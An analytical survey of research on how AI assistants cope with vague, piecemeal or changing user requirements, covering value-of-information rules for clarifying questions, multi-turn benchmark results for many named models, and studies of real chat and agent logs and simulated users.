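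*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version. The assistant estimates how good its best action would be after each possible answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts how good its best action would be without asking. It asks if the difference exceeds the burden of asking. An assistant that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold ignores the stakes. With a threshold of 90%, it would ask about sandwiches when it is 85% sure but not ask about fares when it is 95% sure.

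In the workshop example, leaving out travel matters only if the user meant the 20,000 to include it and at least ten people need to travel. Suppose the assistant gives the first a 50% chance and the second an independent 40% chance, so q, the chance of a wrong guess, is 0.2. Suppose also that L is 1,500, the overspend in the example, and c is 5, for a minute of the user's time. Guessing then costs 300 on average, while asking costs 5. With these values of L and c, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above one in 300.

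People also answer questions wrongly. *CAPTURE* (2026) works out a case with two possible answers, in which the assistant should ask only if its chance of error exceeds the reply's error rate plus the ratio of the question's cost to the cost of a mistake. If 2% of users would answer without thinking of their remote colleagues, asking costs 5 plus 0.02 × 1,500, or 35, which is still far below 300. But the condition rules out many questions about small matters, where the assistant's guess is already about as reliable as a hurried reply.

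Acting first can be better when corrections take little effort. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the value of a likely correction to the value of acting. In one of its tests, a simulated user could correct a wrong answer, and the system often calculated that asking a question would gain nothing. In a plan, this depends on the user being able to see the assumption. If the assistant writes "this excludes travel" and nine in ten of the users who would mind object at once, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,500, or 30, plus a little for the corrections, which is about as good as asking. If the assistant leaves the same guess unstated, it gets almost no corrections, and the expected loss stays close to 300.

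The rule also shows why an assistant gains little by asking about assumptions at random. Settling one of the 12 assumptions for certain raises the chance that all are right only from 0.54 to 0.57. The assistant gains more by asking about the few for which qL is large.

The assistant has to think of them before it can choose them. Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. both use a language model to estimate how likely different intents are, and in Nguyen-Hien et al.'s system the model also proposes the intents. If the model doesn't propose that the user expects the 20,000 to cover fares, the estimated q is zero, and under the rule the assistant should say nothing, however large L is.

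## Experiments with simulated users: requirements that arrive in pieces or change midway

To measure how often an assistant builds on a wrong assumption, researchers need to know what the user wanted all along, and real users rarely write that down. Researchers usually start with a complete task that has a known answer, split it into pieces, and have a simulated user mention the pieces over several turns. This gives exact scores but limits the tests to tasks that a program can grade, so most of the evidence concerns arithmetic, database queries and code instead of plans.

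### Taking a request apart

Most of this work follows *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. The researchers took complete requests from existing test collections, used a language model to split each one into pieces called shards, and then checked and edited the shards by hand. The first shard states the general aim, and each later shard adds one detail.

Laban and colleagues give the example of a school problem in which Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains only 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the sharded version, the user starts by asking how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The next four messages mention his sister, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting. After the fourth message, a model has enough information to answer "three hours", but that answer depends on the unstated assumption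 that snowballs don't melt.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has the whole request and the conversation so far, picks the piece of the request that fits best, and rewords it. The assistant isn't told that details are missing, but if it asks about one, the simulated user can reply with the matching piece. A program scores every full answer the assistant gives, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. The best answer counts, so the assistant gets several attempts in a sharded conversation and only one when it receives the whole task at once.

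The researchers compared three main conditions. The model gets the original request in the full condition, all the pieces as a list in one message in the concatenated condition, and at most one piece per turn in the sharded condition. They also tried having the user repeat earlier pieces, as a possible remedy. They ran 15 models on six kinds of task, with 90 to 120 requests of each kind and ten runs per request, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. When they checked several hundred by hand, they found mistakes by the simulated user or the scoring models in fewer than 5%, and mistakes that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%.

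GPT-4.1's scores are fairly typical of the stronger models:

| Task | Full request | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table caption | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summary of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

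On average across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower in the sharded condition than in the full condition. Models kept 95.1% of their full-condition score in the concatenated condition, so the rewording of the request explains little of this loss.

### Good runs and bad runs

Laban and colleagues ran every request ten times, so they could also measure how much the results varied. They call the 90th percentile of the ten scores "aptitude", which is roughly how well a model does when the conversation goes well, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles "unreliability". From the full to the sharded condition, aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores ranged from 70 to 83 in the full condition and from 20 to 71 in the sharded condition.

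They conclude that models lose much more reliability than ability. Their measurement partly guarantees this result, because four of the six tasks have answers that are simply right or wrong. A model that solves such a task in six runs out of ten scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability, and so does a model that solves it in only two. Aptitude can therefore stay high while the success rate falls a long way.

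The variation is further evidence against the idea that the information is missing, because a model that sometimes solves a task given in pieces must sometimes have received enough information to do so. But someone planning a workshop has only one conversation, so the average score is a better guide to what they can expect.

Even with the randomness in the models' word choice set to its minimum, good and bad runs of sharded conversations still differed by about 30 points. The researchers attribute this gap to small early differences that grow over the conversation.

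Users may not naturally explain a task as slowly as one piece per turn, so Laban and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with larger pieces. They took 31 requests with eight pieces each and merged the pieces so that the user needed anywhere from two to eight turns. Both models became much less reliable once a request was split in two, and the researchers conclude that dividing it further makes little difference. This seems right for GPT-4o-mini, whose gap between good and bad runs ranged from 45 to 65 points with no clear trend. But GPT-4o's gap grew from 19 points with one message to 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. These requests were also more complicated than most in the experiment, which had three to five pieces, so reliability may drop less when a simpler request is split in two.

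### Four proposed causes

The researchers suggest four reasons why models do so badly. The best known is that models answer prematurely, offering a complete solution before they have the details and filling the gaps with assumptions. Models also rely too much on their earlier wrong answers and keep adding to them, which makes later answers bloated. They give too much weight to the first and last messages and neglect the ones in the middle. Finally, they write long replies, which tend to contain more assumptions, and a model may later mistake these for the user's requirements.

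Three of these causes work through the model's own replies, but the model could neglect middle messages even if it had written nothing. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* found that blanking out the earlier replies recovered only a small part of the average loss, so this neglect, or something like it, is probably at least as important as premature answers.

A model that doesn't recognise that something is missing will tend to answer both early and wrongly. The early answer may then be a symptom of the problem, and making the model wait wouldn't necessarily help. Telling the models that the conversation would probably have several turns and an underspecified request raised scores by only about 1%.

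Long replies may explain why reasoning didn't protect the two reasoning models in the experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Their replies were 33% longer on average than those of the other models, which left more room for assumptions.

Liu and colleagues see premature answers less as a fault than as a sensible result of training, which rewards helpful replies and often penalises evasive ones, so a model can reasonably give a provisional answer that suits a typical user. They also argue that models often treat a fragment from the user as confirmation of the previous answer. In the snowball conversation, the user who adds that Jay wants 60 hasn't approved anything the assistant said. That message is even weaker evidence of agreement than "sounds good", but the conversation continues in both cases.

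### Newer models on the same requests

The 15 models in the original experiment date from 2025 or earlier. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with newer models, running each request five times. They report that GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7 when given the full request to 48.5 when the request arrived in pieces. However, its four scores with the full request average 91.1, so the drop is about 43 points rather than 44.

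GPT-4o-mini, a much older and weaker model, fell from 86.9 to 53.6 in the same experiment, starting lower than GPT-5.2 but finishing higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode did better than both when the requirements arrived in pieces, scoring 60.8, but it also lost about 34 points. At least on these tasks, newer, stronger models did not consistently do better in sharded conversations.

The team's one change to the procedure was to put the pieces in a logical order. They say the original experiment shuffled the pieces at random and so created artificial confusion. This is a misreading, since the simulated user in the original chose whichever piece suited the conversation. But the team's results still show that a logical order isn't enough to prevent the loss.

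### Users who change their minds

In a sharded request, the user has one fixed task in mind and reveals more of it each turn, but people often revise their plans. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations in which the user's request develops in three ways. A user looking for a restaurant in New York may add that they are vegan, change New York to Brooklyn, or switch from finding a restaurant to booking one.

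These conversations are built backwards from tasks with known answers. A language model first works out what the user is asking for in a task and under which conditions, and this becomes the end of the conversation. The model then invents an earlier value for a condition, such as New York where the task says Brooklyn, or an earlier task that could plausibly have led to this one. Because every conversation ends at the original task, the original scoring still works.

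They tested nine models on 200 arithmetic problems, 100 database questions, 100 web research questions and 50 software repairs. In the main test, each kind of development occurred twice, so the user made six changes over seven turns. The table gives GPT 5.5's accuracy, in percent, on this test and on simpler versions.

| Conversation | Arithmetic | Database | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
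| Whole task in one message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| User adds details twice | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| User revises details twice | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| User switches task twice | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three, twice each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

In the main test, GPT 5.5 dropped by 18.5 points in arithmetic but by only 6 in software repair, which is three tasks out of 50. In software repair it did slightly better when the user revised details than when it got the whole task at once, so small differences in that column probably mean little.

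Three other models, GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3, scored zero in software repair, although they had solved between 56% and 84% of the tasks from a single message. Tack and colleagues limited agents to 100 tool calls per user message, and agents such as GPT 5.1 reached that limit. Fewer than 4 calls in 100 edited or ran anything, and the rest searched or read files. A zero therefore doesn't mean that a model misunderstood what the user wanted. They also raised the limit to 200 for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which often reached it. DeepSeek then scored 76% in both conditions, but we can't tell how it would have done with a limit of 100.

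Switching tasks was the hardest development in arithmetic and database queries. The model has to drop the old goal but keep the details that still apply. In the workshop example, the user might settle the budget and then ask for an invitation email. The date and venue carry over, but the email shouldn't include the caterer's price.

To see whether models lose track of the goal, the researchers had GPT 5.1 state what the user wanted after every turn of the arithmetic conversations, and another model graded its statements. GPT 5.1 was right 98% of the time when the user added details twice and 96% when the user revised them twice, but only 82% when the user switched tasks twice. Models also did worse when the user made further changes after a switch than when the models had to answer right after it. Apparently, they could follow the new task but had trouble combining what came before the switch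 with what came after.

Changing requirements hurt GPT 5.5 more when the task was harder. Some of the database questions come with a hint about the subject matter. Without the hint, the model's score fell by 3.6% when the request came in a single message and by 9.0% when the requirements changed during the conversation.

These results also cast some doubt on how general the loss from sharding is. Adding details twice lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 3 points in arithmetic and 4 in database queries, and lowered GPT-5.1's by even less. Newer models don't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 was tested in both experiments on arithmetic problems from the same collection. It scored 69.6 when Liu and colleagues gave it the problems in pieces and 83.0 when Tack and colleagues made six changes, including two switches of task.

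One likely reason is that in the conversations that change, the user opens with a definite task and at least one condition, whereas the first piece of a sharded request can be as vague as asking when Jay will be ready. The later messages are also clearer, because the user introduces new details with phrases like "Wait, I forgot to mention". Someone who casually mentions remote staff while planning a workshop gives the assistant less help.

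### Proposals that the user rejects

People also consider changes and decide against them. The model then has to distinguish requirements that were only mentioned from those that are active. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Intent-Eval, a benchmark that adapts 414 tasks from the original sharding experiment.

In one of them, a chef buys four bags of onions. Each bag weighs 50 pounds and a pound costs $1.50, so the chef spends $300. After the simulated user has given the number of bags, the conversation takes one of four courses:

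- it continues with the remaining details;
- the user asks two neutral questions about the number of bags, such as why it matters for the result;
- the user suggests two bags instead of four and then accepts the change, which makes the right answer $150;
- the user makes the same suggestion and then rejects it, which leaves the answer at $300.

Unlike the original experiment, Intent-Eval scores only the final reply. Eight models scored 91.7% on average with the whole task in one message and 55.4% with the task in pieces. The latter average fell to 51.0% with neutral questions, 49.9% with an accepted change and 47.4% with a rejected change. The conditions affected average scores differently depending on the kind of task.

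| Task | One message | In pieces | Neutral questions | Change accepted | Change rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 93.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 57.3 | 53.0 |
| Code | 86.9 | 74.8 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 65.0 |
| Database queries | 91.5 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 31.8 |
| Function calls | 94.8 | 45.6 | 41.5 | 41.8 | 40.9 |

Most of the harm from neutral questions occurred in code, and it varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to 58%, while GPT-5.6-Luna fell only from 93% to 92%. In the coding tasks, the questions were about the function's required name, and a program with any other name fails. Some models may have taken the questions as a hint to change the name, which would be a mistake about the user's intention, but quite a narrow one.

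The effect of a rejected change also depended heavily on the model. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 18.6 points lower than when the task arrived in pieces without interruption, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 2.9 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 2.2. GPT-5.6-Luna was an exception among the stronger models, with a loss of 9.2 points. For several current models, then, a single rejected suggestion lowers scores much less than receiving the task in pieces does.

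Chen and colleagues also put the suggestion and its rejection in the same message as the whole task. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.2%. There was no earlier model reply to cause the drop, so at least part of the problem is in how the model reads the user's words.

They call the problem "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion, meaning that models treat whatever came up in the conversation as still in force. To look for it, they added two more small models, for a total of ten, and examined tasks that a model got right in the uninterrupted conversation but wrong after a rejected change. The rejected value appeared somewhere in the reply in 446 of these 748 errors. After an accepted change, the old value appeared in 201 of 649 new errors.

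One clear case is a problem in which Jairus earns $0.80 per task, Jenny earns $0.50, and the question is how much more Jairus earns for 20 tasks. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus and then said the revision didn't work. GPT-5.6-Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6.

The totals are harder to interpret, partly because the check counted any appearance of the rejected value, including in explanations, where a reply may mention the value only to dismiss it. It would help to know how often correct replies also mentioned it. Chance also affects the totals because each version of a task is a fresh conversation. The ten models made 748 new errors, but their correct answers fell by only 403, so they must have got 345 other tasks right after the rejected change that they had got wrong without it. Nearly half of the new errors could therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

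Several rejected suggestions in a row lowered accuracy much more than one did. In four of the models, accuracy fell by 20.8 points after four suggestions that the user rejected, compared with 8.1 points after four rounds of neutral questions. In both cases, the largest drop came in the first round. This is worrying for planning, which consists largely of comparing and discarding options. A user could easily turn down four venues before choosing one.

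### Database scores that hardly differ between models

Some of the newer models did very well on coding tasks whose requirements arrived in pieces. In Intent-Eval's uninterrupted conversations, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 93% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 95%, both within 3 points of their scores when given the task in a single message. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may have made models more robust on such tasks. The models may also have seen some of the tasks before, because some come from a collection published in 2021, and a model that has seen a task can guess the missing pieces.

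On database queries, by contrast, almost every model scored about 40%. Five of the eight, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, got 45 or 46 of the 107 questions right. This is probably because around 60 of the questions are unusually hard in this format for any model. If the test were measuring how well each model follows a conversation, such different models would be unlikely to score this similarly.

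Errors by the simulated user don't seem to explain the drop in database scores. The researchers inspected 2,317 messages meant to reveal a piece of the requirements and found that 98.6% did so properly. With four or five pieces per task, the faulty messages would affect about 6% of conversations, while those scores fell by more than 50 points.

Scoring only the final replies doesn't fully explain the problem either. The original experiment counted each model's best attempt, yet its strongest models scored only 42% to 51% on the same kind of database task. Both experiments divide up the requests in the same way, so that is a more likely cause.

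A query counts as correct only if it returns exactly what the reference query returns. When a request arrives in pieces, the user may first ask for large stores and say only later that the result should contain just their names. A model that also returns the number of products in each store has given a useful answer, but its query is marked wrong. Tack and colleagues wrote their database conversations from the reference query, so the user always says what to return when setting the task. In those conversations, adding further conditions did not lower GPT 5.1's score and lowered GPT 5.5's by only 4 points.

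The function-calling scores suggest the same thing. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the eight models overall, scored highest when requirements arrived in pieces, at 55.8%, compared with 41.3% for GPT-5.6-Luna. The task requires a function call with no explanatory text around it, so a model that writes more in conversation may lose marks.

The tasks aren't impossible, however. After Chen and colleagues trained one model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, on conversations like these, its score rose from 42% to 64% on database queries and from 40% to 83% on function calls. The training could have taught it to follow the user's requirements, to produce the expected kind of output, or both. A list of the questions each model failed would help settle this. If nearly all the models failed the same 60 or so, the low scores would mostly reflect the test. For now, the arithmetic results seem a safer guide to how much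 models lose in conversation, because a numerical answer leaves less room for mismatches with the expected output.

### Changes that the user only implies

Users in these experiments state every change explicitly, but models sometimes still return to the old value. *When Context Changes* (2026) used 1,200 dialogues in which users stated preferences, such as a favourite kind of music, and later updated them. In one set of 600, the answer matched the current preference 396 times and the old one 82 times.

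Users can also change what they want without saying so. If the person organising the workshop mentions that half the team has moved abroad, the travel budget probably needs to change, even though nobody has mentioned it. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of change over much longer periods, using a program that generates six months of conversations, about 4,300 turns, between an assistant and a simulated user. Occasionally an event in the user's life changes several of their preferences. The user mentions the event but not the new preferences.

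In one example, a user likes to discuss questions in a Socratic style, but starts to prefer direct frameworks after she becomes a chief executive. If she then asks about choosing between being respected and being liked, an assistant that replies with more questions is following a preference she once stated but no longer holds.

The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 such users. Each question offers five replies, and if the preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. If wrong answers were spread evenly, a quarter of them would fit the old preference. The share was higher for all 25 models, although for two of them the difference could be chance.

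Ten models scored below the 20% that blind guessing would achieve. This is partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the conversations. The obvious answer to these questions is usually wrong, so a model that falls back on it does worse than one that guesses at random.

A further experiment distinguished forgetting from failing to infer that a preference had changed. Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so the length of the history wasn't the problem. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points, so they could at least sometimes use the new preference when told about it.

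It's less clear that the assistants should have worked out for themselves that preferences had changed. To make the simulated changes realistic, Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six related preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by a large shift in two or more of the six. So an assistant that kept to the old preferences would have been right after most events.

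No one can tell which style of discussion the user now prefers just from learning that they became a chief executive. Some of the histories contain later conversations that reveal the new preference, and a model that misses those has made a mistake. When the event is the only clue, it would often be sensible to ask the user, but a multiple-choice question doesn't allow that. The result is still relevant to planning because it shows that models tend to keep an old assumption when the evidence against it is indirect, but it doesn't measure how often a careful person would have noticed the change.

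### Long conversations with many requirements

A plan usually depends on more details than an arithmetic problem does. For *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) wrote 209 conversations in Chinese, each 12 to 76 turns long, that mix relevant details with unrelated talk. They based the conversations on six kinds of failure they had found in real chatbot use. In one conversation, the user mentions early on that the couch is covered in cat hair, then more than 40 turns later asks for flowers that are easy to grow at home. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so an assistant that recommends them has assumed there are no pets to consider.

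Of the 22 model configurations the researchers tested, GPT-5.5 did best. It met 77.2% of the requirements, weighted by importance, but met every requirement in only 41.1% of its replies. Grok 4.5 was close behind, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers picked the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly because models found them difficult, so neither figure is an estimate of how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

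Under the formula p^k, the gap between the two figures would be much larger. A task has about 30 scoring items on average, and a model that met each of them 77% of the time, independently of the others, would almost never meet all 30. GPT-5.5 met every item in about two replies out of five, so its errors must cluster in certain conversations. The scoring adds to this clustering, because in half of the categories a single serious error, such as recommending the lilies, sets the whole score to zero.

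The conversations also show that a model can remember a requirement and still fail to apply it. In one of the cat tasks, Grok 4.5 recalled that the user had a cat and that lilies were toxic, then recommended other flowers that are toxic to cats. In another task, the user revised a set of prices several times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a price that the user had already replaced. Ye and colleagues attribute this error to the model's earlier replies, which still contained the old values.

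Removing the assistant's replies from the history made models better at tracking revised values but worse at recalling details from early in the conversation. This fits the mixed results of the experiment that blanked out earlier replies. A model's own replies can preserve an outdated assumption, but they can also help it recall something the user said 40 turns ago.

Reasoning helped more here than in the original sharding experiment, raising the weighted score by 7 to 14 points in the five models that can run with or without it. It helped least in tasks where the right response was to hold back. In one, a user at a pharmaceutical company sets out the formal conditions for quarantining a batch of medicine. The user later mentions warning signs that don't meet those conditions and asks for a list of quarantine actions. The assistant should record what is known and what is still pending, without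 writing the plan. No configuration scored above 65% on tasks of this kind.

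## What logs of real conversations show, and how real users differ from simulated ones

Simulated users may not behave as people do. Logs of real conversations avoid that problem, but a wrong assumption shows up in them only if someone reacts to it.

### Friction in conversations with Claude

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied a random sample of 249,834 conversations held on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, during two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, they never read the conversations. They wrote questions, a language model answered them for each conversation, and an Anthropic tool called Clio returned only grouped results.

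Shao and colleagues define friction as anything that impedes or slows the user's progress toward their goal. The model labeled 49.7% of the conversations as having friction. The last column of the table shows Shao and colleagues' figures multiplied by 49.7%.

| Where the friction came from | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A vague request that the model then misinterpreted | 42.0% | 20.9% |
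| The model alone | 38.6% | 19.2% |
| The user alone | 19.4% | 9.6% |

The workshop conversation would probably belong in the first row, but a labelling model might instead blame the user alone for not mentioning travel. Almost all the friction in the third row also came from vague requests. Adding those cases to the first row gives about 30% of all conversations, a total that depends less on how the model assigned blame. The total may still include conversations in which the assistant sensibly asked what the user meant, because the definition of friction covers "clarification loops".

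Vague requests are common. On a six-point scale of precision, users scored 2.74 on average and most often scored 2, which means they gave a general direction without much detail. Even a score of 3 means key constraints are missing. In 41% of conversations, the user got the lowest score for breaking up the work because they asked for the whole result at once.

When more was at stake, people mainly talked for longer. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for private tasks with no lasting consequences and 12.4 for high-stakes tasks, such as contracts and regulatory filings. Precision rose by only 21%, and users revealed their requirements only 8% more gradually. Some of the extra turns were probably questions about the answers, since 21% of high-stakes users mainly asked for explanations, compared with 11% in the next tier down. The assistant can build further on a wrong assumption in a longer conversation,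 although the user also has more chances to notice it.

In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users tried to fix the problem. About half corrected the misunderstanding or supplied what was missing, and 22.3% tried the request again in another form. The labelling model labelled the friction productive, meaning it led to clarification, refinement or learning, in 61.8% of cases where users made a direct correction, 67.1% where they asked questions to check for a misunderstanding, and 81.5% where they challenged the model's reasoning. Rewording did worse, and was entirely unproductive in 19.8% of cases. That makes sense for unstated assumptions, because a user can reword "a workshop under 20,000" many times without mentioning fares.

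These percentages don't show that challenging the model causes better outcomes. A user who can challenge its reasoning has already found the weak point. The same kind of model also labelled both the user's response and the outcome from the same transcript, and it may have counted a clear correction as progress.

The sample is large, but the labels were tested on few conversations. For each measure, the researchers labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's accuracy was 56% at first, and they revised its instructions until it labelled all ten correctly. They couldn't check its labels on the Claude.ai conversations. Even if the model had labelled ten fresh conversations correctly, its error rate could still be as high as about 26%. The sample also leaves out Claude Code and Claude Cowork,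 Anthropic's agent products, in which the model can do much more work before the user sees a result.

The study's biggest gap for unstated assumptions is that it counts only visible trouble. The workshop conversation contains friction because the user mentioned the remote staff. If the user had closed the chat and discovered the cost of the fares a week later, the transcript would have ended in agreement. The 21% figure leaves out wrong assumptions that nobody noticed and includes small misreadings that a single message corrected, so it is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of conversations with a wrong assumption.

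### How rarely assistants check what users mean

Researchers had noticed well before this that models do little grounding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Omar Shaikh and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to replace one speaker in recorded conversations between people. It produced 64.3% fewer follow-up questions and 83.4% fewer acknowledgements than the people had. In two of the three sets of conversations, one of emotional support and one of persuasion, it never asked for clarification.

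*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares logs of real users' conversations from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label each turn by its function, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human ones on a small sample.

| Share of turns | Chatbot logs | Person playing the assistant |
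|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User corrects the assistant or restates a request | 23% | 7% |

According to the paper's abstract, models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, but the humans in that comparison were the chatbots' own users. People who played the assistant clarified just as rarely as the chatbots did, so the chatbots' 2% rate alone isn't evidence of a failing.

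The larger difference is in follow-up questions, which ask for more information without suggesting that anything was unclear. Chatbot users asked 15.6 times as many of these as the chatbots did, whereas MultiWOZ users asked only 1.7 times as many as the person playing the assistant. Someone booking a hotel room for a customer will ask how many nights the customer wants instead of assuming a number. But MultiWOZ conversations are about narrow tasks like this, and Shaikh and colleagues warn against comparing the collections directly.

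The 23% consists of 18% corrections and 5% restatements. A restart here is a new session that the user opens by correcting or restating something they asked in the previous 30 minutes. Elsewhere the paper describes restarts as more common than corrections, although it puts them at only 10.7% of sessions, so it may have swapped the 18% and 5%, which wouldn't change the total. Shao and colleagues found restarts in only 0.8% of conversations with friction, but their data probably misses some failures because they couldn't see users who left one chat and started another.

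Misunderstandings also clustered within conversations. In WildChat, users addressed a misunderstanding in 12% of first turns, but after one such turn, the chance that the next turn would also address one was 30%. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Difficult requests could explain some of this clustering, as with the clustered errors of agents.

Shaikh and colleagues also tried to predict from the user's message alone whether the conversation would go wrong. Their trained forecaster scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and GPT-4o-mini with a few examples scored 0.51. The message seems to contain only weak signs of later trouble. This fits the workshop example, in which travel mattered only because of how many people worked remotely.

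The researchers then used the forecaster's most confident predictions to build a test called RIFTS, with 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. Seven models from 2025 or earlier almost always answered directly when no question was needed, but they asked the expected kind of question in only 2.22% of the other cases. When the researchers used a similar forecaster to prompt Llama 3.1 8B to ask, its overall score rose to 54%, compared with an average of 23% for the unaided models, so the model could ask but didn't by default.

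It's less clear that a clarifying question was always the right reply. For example, the test calls for one in response to "What causes tailbone pain?", but many people would rather have a general answer first. RIFTS bases the replies it calls for on what users were likely to do next, and it didn't check whether a question would have left them better off.

### Agents that stop to ask

Newer agent products do ask questions, at least in programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. On complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. New users interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. If Anthropic also counted questions per turn, the agent must have asked considerably more often than the chatbots in the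 older logs.

When the agent stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches 35% of the time and clarifying a vague or incomplete request 13% of the time. When users interrupted, they were supplying missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time and changing their requirements only 5% of the time. Combined with the interruption rates, the 32% figure suggests that users interrupted to correct or inform the agent in roughly 2 or 3 of every 100 turns. This estimate leaves out any corrections they made after the agent finished.

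Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it stops. The logs also can't show how many open choices the agent settled without asking. Elsewhere, Anthropic says that getting agents to pursue the goals users really want, which includes knowing when to ask, is "one of the harder unsolved problems in agent development".

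Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made around 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. The agent therefore made nearly a third of the planning decisions. A model compiled these decisions from the transcripts, and it would probably have missed an omission like the workshop fares, because nobody consciously decided on it.

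People who knew the subject recovered better when a session went wrong. Users whom the model rated as novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions without achieving anything, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Experts can probably spot a bad assumption in the output more easily. However, one of the signs the model used to identify experts was that they corrected Claude rather than being corrected by it, so the rating already partly reflects the skill it is supposed to explain.

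### Simulated users who are too easy to work with

Researchers can also use logs to check how closely the simulated users in laboratory tests resemble real ones. For *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, including travel planning, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Among the simulators, GPT-4o-mini averaged 418 words when told to act as a human user, and GPT-5.2 averaged 2,102 when also given a description of the person it was playing. The simulated users generally revealed more about their lives and plans, and they praised the assistant much more.

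Users who write 14 times as much leave fewer gaps for the assistant to fill, so tests with them should make assistants look better than they are. Sharded tests avoid much of this problem because they limit the user to one piece of the task per turn. The users' praise could instead make an assistant look worse if it treats each compliment as approval of everything in its last answer, but Liu, Yun and colleagues didn't test that.

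In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model, UserLM-8b, to behave more like a real user by writing the user's side of a conversation rather than the assistant's. They trained it on about 344,000 WildChat conversations, each paired with a short summary of what the user wanted. UserLM-8b and two ordinary assistants then played the user in 65 arithmetic and programming tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant.

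| | GPT-4o-mini as user | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats required details | 31.8% | 9.4% | 54.3% |
| Leaves out optional details | 10.9% | 14.6% | 37.7% |
| Adds demands of its own | 9.5% | 1.1% | 43.8% |
| Range of average conversation lengths, in turns | 3.7–5.7 | 4.0–5.4 | 2.1–6.7 |
| Assistant's score | 73.2 | 74.6 | 57.4 |

Naous and colleagues conclude that assistants struggle more with realistic users, which is plausible, but the 17-point drop probably overstates the effect. UserLM-8b's messages included only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with around 85% for the other two, so the assistant sometimes had less to work with. The added demands also changed the task. If a user suddenly asks for a function to be named "rabbit", the assistant may do so, and the program may then fail a test written for the original request. Real users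 do add demands, but a fair test would have to score the new task.

Real users may also give up after the second wrong answer, or leave satisfied with a plan that is wrong, without mentioning the remaining details. Simulated users in sharded tests don't leave this way, so the laboratory results are too optimistic in this respect. Naous and colleagues tested whether simulators could tell when the real user had ended a conversation, using a score that balances missed endings against false ones. GPT-4o scored 1.4 out of 100 and UserLM-8b scored 63.5.

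Ordinary assistants may also be too easily led when they simulate users. In another test, the assistant admitted that it couldn't answer a question and suggested talking about something else. Playing the user, GPT-4o accepted the change of subject in 29% of cases and UserLM-8b in 5%. There's no figure for people, but if they are closer to UserLM-8b, free-form simulations will make it too easy for an assistant to replace the user's goal with its own.

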